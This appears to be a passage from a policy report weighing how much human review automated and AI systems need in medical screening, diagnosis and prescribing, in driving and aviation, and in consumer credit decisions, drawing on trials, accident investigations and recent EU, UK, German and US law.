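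The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the program's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to prevent errors and spares the family doctor the blame for an image she is not trained to read. Other companies have since entered the market, and the FDA's product database, *TPLC*, lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the same class.

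### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a harder case because a radiologist looks for dozens of conditions at once. Oxipit's ChestLink received its European CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. It writes the report on an image without a radiologist only if it is highly confident that the image is normal. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, has used it for check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

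*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports the results of a Danish study of ChestLink that covered 1,529 patients. The program cleared 120 of the 429 normal images and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. A program this cautious misses few abnormal images but saves radiologists little work, because they still have to read more than nine images out of ten.

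The most impressive figures in the review warrant caution. In a Moscow study that the reviewers ran themselves, a program cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from preventive check-ups and missed only 290 abnormal ones. The review also reports a specificity of 100%, meaning no false alarms, which is hard to believe. It would mean that about 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, but elsewhere the review puts the usual share at between 1% and 20%.

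A British trial gives a better idea of what a radiologist adds. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a different program at five hospital sites for a year without letting it influence care. It classed 12,422 of 63,083 images as normal. After experts reviewed the cases where the program and the radiologists' reports disagreed, 31 clinically significant misses remained. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all images, but radiologists would stop reading only the images that the program cleared, and among those the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. If a radiologist needs two minutes per image, she would spend more than 13 hours reading cleared images for each significant finding the program had missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else she could do with the time. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*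 (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

British hospitals cannot currently let software evaluate X-rays without a human. Under the official *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, software may support the evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, but Nash and colleagues read the regulations in the same way, since a human operator must sign the report. They add that patients would need a way to opt out under Article 22 of the UK GDPR. That article no longer applies in the UK. The stricter rule on sensitive data probably would apply, because an X-ray is health data, and under that rule an opt-out would not be enough. Nor would it be enough for a clinic in the EU, like the one in Kaunas.

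If the law changed, hospitals would lose their usual way of finding errors, which is to compare radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images the program clears.

### One reader or two in breast screening

In Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, so a program can save a great deal of work while at least one radiologist still reads each one. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each examination and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

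| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The most important of these results is the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because they include cancers that radiologists missed. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than 20%, and it did. It found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening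 was statistically significant, and an earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing the second reader for low-risk women but provides no evidence for replacing both readers. It also used only one AI system and one type of mammography device, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

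### Diagnosis with a program's advice

Experience matters because a wrong suggestion from a program can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

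| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good program's would be, which should have made the participants more suspicious. The result is compatible with MASAI, because a program that is seldom wrong can improve average performance even if doctors miss most of its mistakes.

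Trials of doctors using language models, the technology behind chatbots, show the same tension. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored about 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) reports better results from a trial of 70 clinicians, using a model adapted for working with doctors. Accuracy was 85% for clinicians who saw the model's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own first, and 75% for those with only conventional resources. The order made no significant difference, so asking doctors for their own view first may protect their independence without improving their accuracy.

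In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians perform when a model gives wrong advice. All 44 physicians in the trial, which took place in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The course did not make them reliable at catching the model's mistakes. Those who received correct advice in all six cases scored about 85%, while those who received deliberately wrong advice in three scored about 73%.

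These trials don't support removing the doctor from diagnosis, even though newer models would probably score higher on their own. The trials used written cases in which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record, and obtaining those facts is much of a doctor's diagnostic work. A program that reads only the record cannot feel a swollen abdomen or notice that a patient is hiding how much she drinks. Doctors are also legally responsible for diagnosis in most places. From August 2028, the AI Act's oversight duties will apply to high-risk diagnostic software in the EU.

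### Loss of clinical skill

A doctor can correct a program only if she can still do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

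This was not a randomised trial. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had come to expect the program's help, and that would be easier to reverse. Either a loss of skill or a loss of attention would be a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors when the software fails.

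If an autonomous program clears the normal chest X-rays, radiologists see only the difficult ones, and Nash and colleagues warn that they may lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would have fewer chances to develop it. The paper suggests mixing some normal images back into radiologists' lists, which would also provide the audit sample. For colonoscopy, a department could schedule regular sessions without AI and compare detection rates. These sessions should be few, because doctors might miss an adenoma that the AI would have found.

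### Prescription renewals in Utah

US laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract that includes safety and privacy rules, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

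The program covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, such as high blood pressure and depression. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew controlled substances or injections. The patient confirms her identity and answers questions about her health, and the program checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If something looks wrong, it passes her to a doctor. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the program to the same standard as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

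Doctors were still reviewing all of the prescription renewals handled by Doctronic's AI in Utah months after the launch, although Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* described the renewals as happening without human oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months in, states that a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing requests after seven months. In the second phase, the company is to check a 10% sample.

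The agreement rates from the first five months are high, but the review process limits what they show. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information before approving, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This second review could only raise the rate of agreement, because nobody rechecked the approvals in the same way. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the program had gathered, so they would not know about a new rash if the program had not asked about it. The state has begun an independent review, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to patients' existing health records.

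The state had received no reports of serious harm when it wrote its status page, but the trial was small and doctors approved each renewal, so it provides little evidence of how safe the program would be without that approval. Checking a 10% sample would not establish its safety either. If the program wrongly renewed one prescription in 1,000, it would make ten such mistakes in 10,000 renewals, and reviewers would see one of them on average. Sampling can help detect a common fault, but it would not protect the patients affected by the other nine mistakes.

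Utah has nevertheless gone further. Since 5 October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, has offered AI-written first prescriptions for acne, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' within about a week after. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% each month. The trial covers only eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so reviewing prescriptions after they go out is easier to defend here than for a heart drug. But each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, so that clinician could be blamed for a decision she never saw. A third company, August AI, may renew prescriptions under similar stages of review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah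 Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The FDA oversees software that directly affects medical care, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA had taken no position when the trial began. A company that copied the Utah model in another state would need a similar waiver there and would face the same uncertainty about federal law.

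### Insurers' refusals

Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a program at Cigna, a large American insurer, that checked whether the company accepted each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

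Cigna replied that the program sped up payment for common, inexpensive services, and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. Patients could still end up with the bill, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The program used simple matching, so the problem can arise without AI, but a language model that drafts a convincing reason for each refusal would make it easier to sign without reading.

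Cigna had a doctor's signature on every refusal, so a law requiring only a signature would have changed nothing. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter because it bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and her individual circumstances. A similar Arizona rule, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and exercise independent judgement.

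Neither law sets a minimum review time, but 1.2 seconds is too short to consider anyone's history, and an inspector can find reviews that short in the insurer's own records. A larger gap is that federal law largely shields plans from state insurance rules when employers pay their staff's medical costs themselves, as many American employers do.

SB 1120 allows insurers to use software to approve claims. This is sensible because an approval gives the patient what her doctor asked for, and insurers already have a financial reason to guard against wrong payments.

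### Where no specialist is available

Doctors' organisations object to autonomous AI even where it performs well in tests. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said in comments reported by HealthDay that AI should not practise medicine on its own unless it meets the same high standards as people, which he doubts it can. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes for a prescription renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it. British radiology bodies want AI to "enhance, not replace" clinical expertise, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*. Patients seem to agree. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology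 but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but Aaron's point stands, because a renewal is often the only time anyone asks how the patient is. The objection is weaker where no doctor would have asked. Utah's officials defend the trial partly by citing the shortage of rural clinicians, and researchers have tested AI eye screening in Zambia for a similar reason. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because she cannot get an appointment may be in more danger than one whose prescription a program renews after asking too few questions.

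A shortage of specialists does not always justify letting AI decide alone. Clinics can send eye photographs to a specialist in a distant city if somebody pays her to read them. A positive result also does little for a patient who cannot get treatment, so a health service that buys screening software needs to fund treatment too. In some places the best use of AI may be to support less specialised staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible errors, but the clinicians made the final decision. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which made the model, was a partner in the study.

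### A verdict for each task

| Decision | Human involvement that law and evidence support | What could justify less |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | The program gives the result alone, a specialist examines everyone it flags, and people audit a sample of negative results | Nothing further, because specialists must treat the disease |
| Clearing normal chest X-rays | A radiologist reports each image in Britain; elsewhere a program may clear images only where the law allows it and a local silent trial shows few serious misses | A change in British law, with continuous random checks |
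| Breast screening | At least one radiologist reads every mammogram, and two read the high-risk ones | A randomised trial without any reader for the lowest-risk women |
| Diagnosing a patient with symptoms | A doctor decides and can consult a program | Trials with real patients in which the program also gathers the facts |
| Renewing a prescription | A clinician approves each renewal | Independent results showing that the program notices side effects and interactions |
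| Starting a new drug | A clinician approves each prescription, with later review only for trials of very low-risk products | Good results from those trials, drug by drug |
| Refusing coverage on medical grounds | A clinician reads the file and decides before the refusal takes effect | Nothing, while the insurer profits from wrong refusals |
| Approving coverage | The program may decide alone, with audits | Already minimal |

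The conclusion about renewals is the most likely to change soon. Utah could speed this up by testing the program with actors who pose as patients with known side effects. This would cover the cases that worry doctors without putting real patients at risk.

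## Transport

A driver whose car hands back control on a motorway may have only a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and act, whereas a radiologist can usually take another minute over an image.

### How long drivers take to resume control

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once, so she is on the loop. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, and the driver may do something else until it signals her to take over. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car can reach a safe stop without anyone's help, but it drives itself only in certain areas or conditions.

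Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after a warning or hazard to respond by braking, steering or pressing a button. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in that time. The average fell to 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds in experiments that tested its effect. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

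These figures probably make drivers look safer than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages left out participants who never reacted. Touching the wheel also doesn't mean a driver has the car under control, and some drivers who responded quickly braked or steered dangerously. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of takeovers on real roads, likewise warns that faster takeovers are not necessarily safer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

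The slowest drivers matter more than the average when setting a safe time limit for taking over from the car. If one driver in a thousand is asleep when the car signals her to take over, a million requests will produce a thousand failures, even if everyone else responds in two seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to derive a safe limit from their data. They cite two earlier reviews. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate.

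UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered level 3 lane-keeping systems since 2021, also uses ten seconds. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least that long before it starts to stop. This works for events the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway. If a child runs into the road, there isn't enough time to hand over control, so a level 3 car must handle that emergency by itself.

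### Three accidents

Official investigations of three accidents show what can happen when a person, an automatic warning or an automatic control system has final authority.

| Accident | Who or what had the last word | Time available | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | A safety driver | 5.6 seconds after the car first detected the pedestrian | The driver was looking down |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Pilots with conflicting instructions | About 35 seconds after the automatic warning | One crew obeyed the controller, the other the warning |
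| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A system that kept acting until the pilots switched it off | Several minutes | The pilots did not stop it for good |

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Its design made no allowance for jaywalkers, according to Fortune (2019).

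Uber's automated driving system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, about half the time drivers took on average to take control in experiments on urgent takeovers. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make the crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act instead. She had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show for about five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

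NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But they also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had not prepared for. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one, switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and rarely checked its recordings of how operators behaved. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Her position resembled what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although she could have seen the danger by looking up.

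Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it already knew about, but it points to the better remedy. A car that is about to hit someone should brake without waiting for a person, even if it is too late to avoid the collision.

**Überlingen.** On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, sets out the sequence. Both aircraft were at the same altitude and carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew whether to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

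Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS commanded the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the climb command, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided.

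The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him by telephone. The rules were also unclear, and the Russian crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, took the same view, with an exception only for fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A pilot still flies the manoeuvre but has little discretion over it, which is justified because TCAS advice protects both aircraft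 only if neither crew does the opposite.

**The Boeing 737 MAX.** Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that false readings from one sensor activated MCAS on both flights. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

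On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but they disabled the automatic movement with two cutout switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used these switches, but the nose still tended to drop and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, someone appears from the flight data to have turned the system back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

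Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the speed and altitude warnings that the same sensor failure would trigger. According to the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020), the manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The German broadcaster DW reported that Indonesian investigators found Boeing's assumptions consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. A manufacturer that relies on a human response should therefore test that response with ordinary crews and every alarm that would sound in a real failure.

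The Überlingen collision supports giving an automatic system priority over a person, but the 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous that can be. TCAS had current data from both aircraft, which the controller lacked, and it coordinated its advice to the two crews. MCAS acted on one sensor even though another on the same aircraft gave a different reading. An automatic system should take priority only if it has better information than the person and can detect when that information is wrong. If it can fail undetected, the crew need a simple way to switch it off and keep it off.

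### Crash rates without a driver

Most of the useful data on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo later reported similar results on its website for 127 million miles up to September 2025.

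Insurance claims provide another measure, because they don't depend on whether someone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human-driven cars.

The differences are too large to dismiss, but Waymo employees wrote the first study and co-wrote the second. The first also relies on assumptions about how many human crashes go unreported. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The results apply only to Waymo's software and the places where it drives.

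Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion from this mileage. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles before chance became an unlikely explanation for its lower death rate. Crash counts also miss other dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

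These studies compare software with human drivers, so they don't show whether a safety driver would make Waymo's cars even safer. The takeover studies suggest that she would add little in the last two seconds before a crash, though she might notice a school bus earlier.

### Remote assistants

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car's software cannot reliably determine how to pass a blocked lane, it can request help from a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a route while the software continues to drive. Because assistants must first study the camera images, they cannot prevent an imminent collision, so they handle situations in which the car can wait.

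One assistant can serve many cars as long as they don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars could treat the dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked for confirmation, and that the surge of requests caused delays that added to congestion. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours. On average, fewer than two assistants are busy. If 300 cars ask for help within the same minute, ten assistants need half an hour to answer them all. An operator should therefore plan staffing for the worst failure that could affect many cars at once, and give the cars a way to wait safely without blocking the road.

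### Moving the duty from driver to company

Traffic law traditionally holds the driver responsible, which makes little sense if the car was driving itself and the person behind the wheel was allowed to read a book. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers responsibility for driving to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. To be authorised, this company must be of good repute and financially sound, which makes it harder for owners to avoid liability by operating through a company with no assets. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

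Under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself if someone has to monitor it, ready to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot get authorisation for a car that depends on the kind of supervision that failed in Tempe. The government must also set safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Some authorised cars will still need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over when prompted. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. The car must give her enough time to respond to a prompt to take over, and must deal safely with the situation if she does not. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, so its length matters a great deal. Journeys without a user-in-charge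 need a licensed operator that detects and responds to problems. Injured people can claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 Act.

International rules are changing in the same way. A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote in June. It would require manufacturers to present a documented safety case, manage safety throughout the system's life and report on its performance in use. Under the usual timetable, a regulation adopted in June takes effect the following January, so manufacturers could not yet rely on it in December 2026. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals.

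In the US, federal regulators oversee vehicle safety and recalls, while states decide who may operate driverless cars. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences, whether or not the owner was in the car. Since May 2026, companies have also needed state authorisation to run commercial driverless services in Texas. In California, police could not issue a ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which is weaker than a fine but gives the state a record of repeated violations.

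### Who should decide

| Task | Who or what should have the last word | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at level 2 | The driver, except in the final moments before a crash | Watch the road continuously, with the car checking that she does |
| Driving at level 3 | The system, until the driver has taken over | Take over after a warning of about ten seconds or more |
| Driving at level 4 | The system, within the conditions for which it has evidence of safety | Set those conditions and audit crashes and violations |
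| Avoiding a collision on the road | Automatic braking | Test the system and investigate its failures |
| Avoiding a collision between aircraft | TCAS, unless following it creates a greater danger | Fly the manoeuvre and tell the controller |
| Supervising a fleet | Software for immediate safety, people for unusual situations | Answer requests and look for faults that affect many cars |
| Grounding aircraft or halting a fleet | An official independent of the operator | Weigh incomplete evidence and decide when service may resume |

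The last task leaves the most time for human judgement, but officials can still act too late. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the second crash. They could reduce the risk of acting too late by agreeing in advance on a level of estimated danger that triggers a grounding unless an official justifies keeping the aircraft in service.

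An operator should also be free to halt its own fleet at once, and software can do this faster than a person when many vehicles develop the same fault. After a serious accident, however, the operator should need an independent official's approval to restart its vehicles, because it loses money while they stand idle and it controls much of the evidence. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

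## Finance

A bank or insurer can take a day to decide on a loan or a policy, so these decisions can wait for a person. Trading programs and payment systems have to act within seconds or less, which is too fast to wait for one.

### The right to have a loan decision reviewed

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives people who apply for consumer loans a right to human intervention. Under Article 18, they can obtain an explanation of the credit assessment, state their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

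This right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it still applies if a loan officer meaningfully reviews every refusal. The directive also covers "buy now, pay later" purchases for the first time, so the right may extend to people refused credit for small purchases such as shoes.

Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The Commission sent formal notices to 23 countries that had not reported full transposition, according to the Cypriot news agency CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Germany was among them but has since passed its law. A directive does not by itself bind a private lender, so applicants in a country without national rules must rely mainly on the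 GDPR.

Countries have little freedom to go further, because the directive generally forbids both stricter and weaker consumer protection on the matters it covers. Markus Tschank, a member of Austria's FPÖ party, complained about this in the Nationalrat (2026). A country would probably struggle to add a rule to its consumer credit law requiring a person to approve every loan refusal in advance.

### One refused loan

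Suppose a woman in Cologne applies for an €8,000 car loan, repayable at €250 a month. The bank's program takes her income of €1,300 from her latest payslip, subtracts €1,100 of regular expenses, and refuses the loan because she has only €200 left. But she is on parental leave, and a letter from her employer shows that she will return to her full pay of €2,400 in two months.

The bank must tell the applicant about the refusal without delay. It must also tell her that the assessment was automated, that she can have a person review it, and how to contest the decision.

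Article 18 does not list the documents a reviewer must see, but nobody can review an assessment without the figures behind it and whatever the applicant has added. The bank needs relevant and accurate information on the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and must verify it where necessary. A reviewer who sees only a credit agency's score does not have this information, and the directive forbids assessments based only on credit history. The bank may not use health data, other sensitive data or information from social networks. If an applicant had lost income through illness, the reviewer could consider the gap in her earnings but probably not the diagnosis.

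The reviewer can correct the income figure and take the employer's letter into account, but she can grant the loan only if the applicant is likely to repay it as agreed. Once the bank has signed, it cannot use a faulty assessment as grounds to cancel the loan or worsen its terms, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This protects borrowers but may also make reviewers cautious, because the bank can lose €8,000 by wrongly approving a loan but only a customer by wrongly refusing one.

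The bank must document its assessment procedures and keep the information it used. Article 18 does not expressly require the reviewer to record her reasons, but without a record the bank would find it hard to prove that she did more than repeat the program's result. She should write down what she read, what the applicant told her, and why she changed or kept the decision.

Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will do much for consumers. One reason for doubt is that Article 18 sets no deadline for the review, so someone else may buy the car in the meantime. Still, review on request suits most loans, because the bank can usually lend the money a week later.

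### Germany's new rules on scoring

Germany used the same legislation to respond to the SCHUFA ruling, which had left unclear whether any German law allowed automated credit scoring. The Bundestag passed the act on 17 April 2026, and a new section 37a of the federal data protection act took effect on 20 November. It permits automated decisions based on certain scores about a person's future behaviour or ability to pay, within limits set out in the legal committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Scores may not use sensitive data, age, gender, name, address, social media data, or payments into and out of bank accounts.

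The old law allowed companies to use addresses to score people as long as they also used other data. The committee thought this rule was too easy to circumvent and did too little against discrimination. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, objected to the complete ban on address data and argued that the draft did not create legal certainty. The ban is justified, because scoring by address can penalise someone for her neighbours' debts, and companies may still compare addresses to detect fraud.

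Anyone affected can contest a decision based on such a score, state their view and have a human decide. Each company has to honour these rights only for its own decisions, so the woman in Cologne would probably have to contest the score with the credit agency and the refusal with the bank.

The government expects people to review only a small share of cases. Its cost estimate assumes that 5% of eight million enquiries a year have an unfavourable result and that 5% of the people affected contest it. That makes 20,000 challenges and leaves 380,000 unfavourable results that nobody reviews. The estimate allows 15 minutes and €8.50 for each challenge, including the time to gather data and draft a reply. This is enough time to correct a misread payslip but hardly enough to assess complicated finances. The committee calls the number of challenges a very rough guess, so regulators should compare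 it with the actual figure. Lenders should also have someone read a random sample of uncontested refusals.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

A lender in Ohio must give a rejected applicant reasons but does not have to offer human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards is not enough.

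If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit agency and disclose any score it relied on. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

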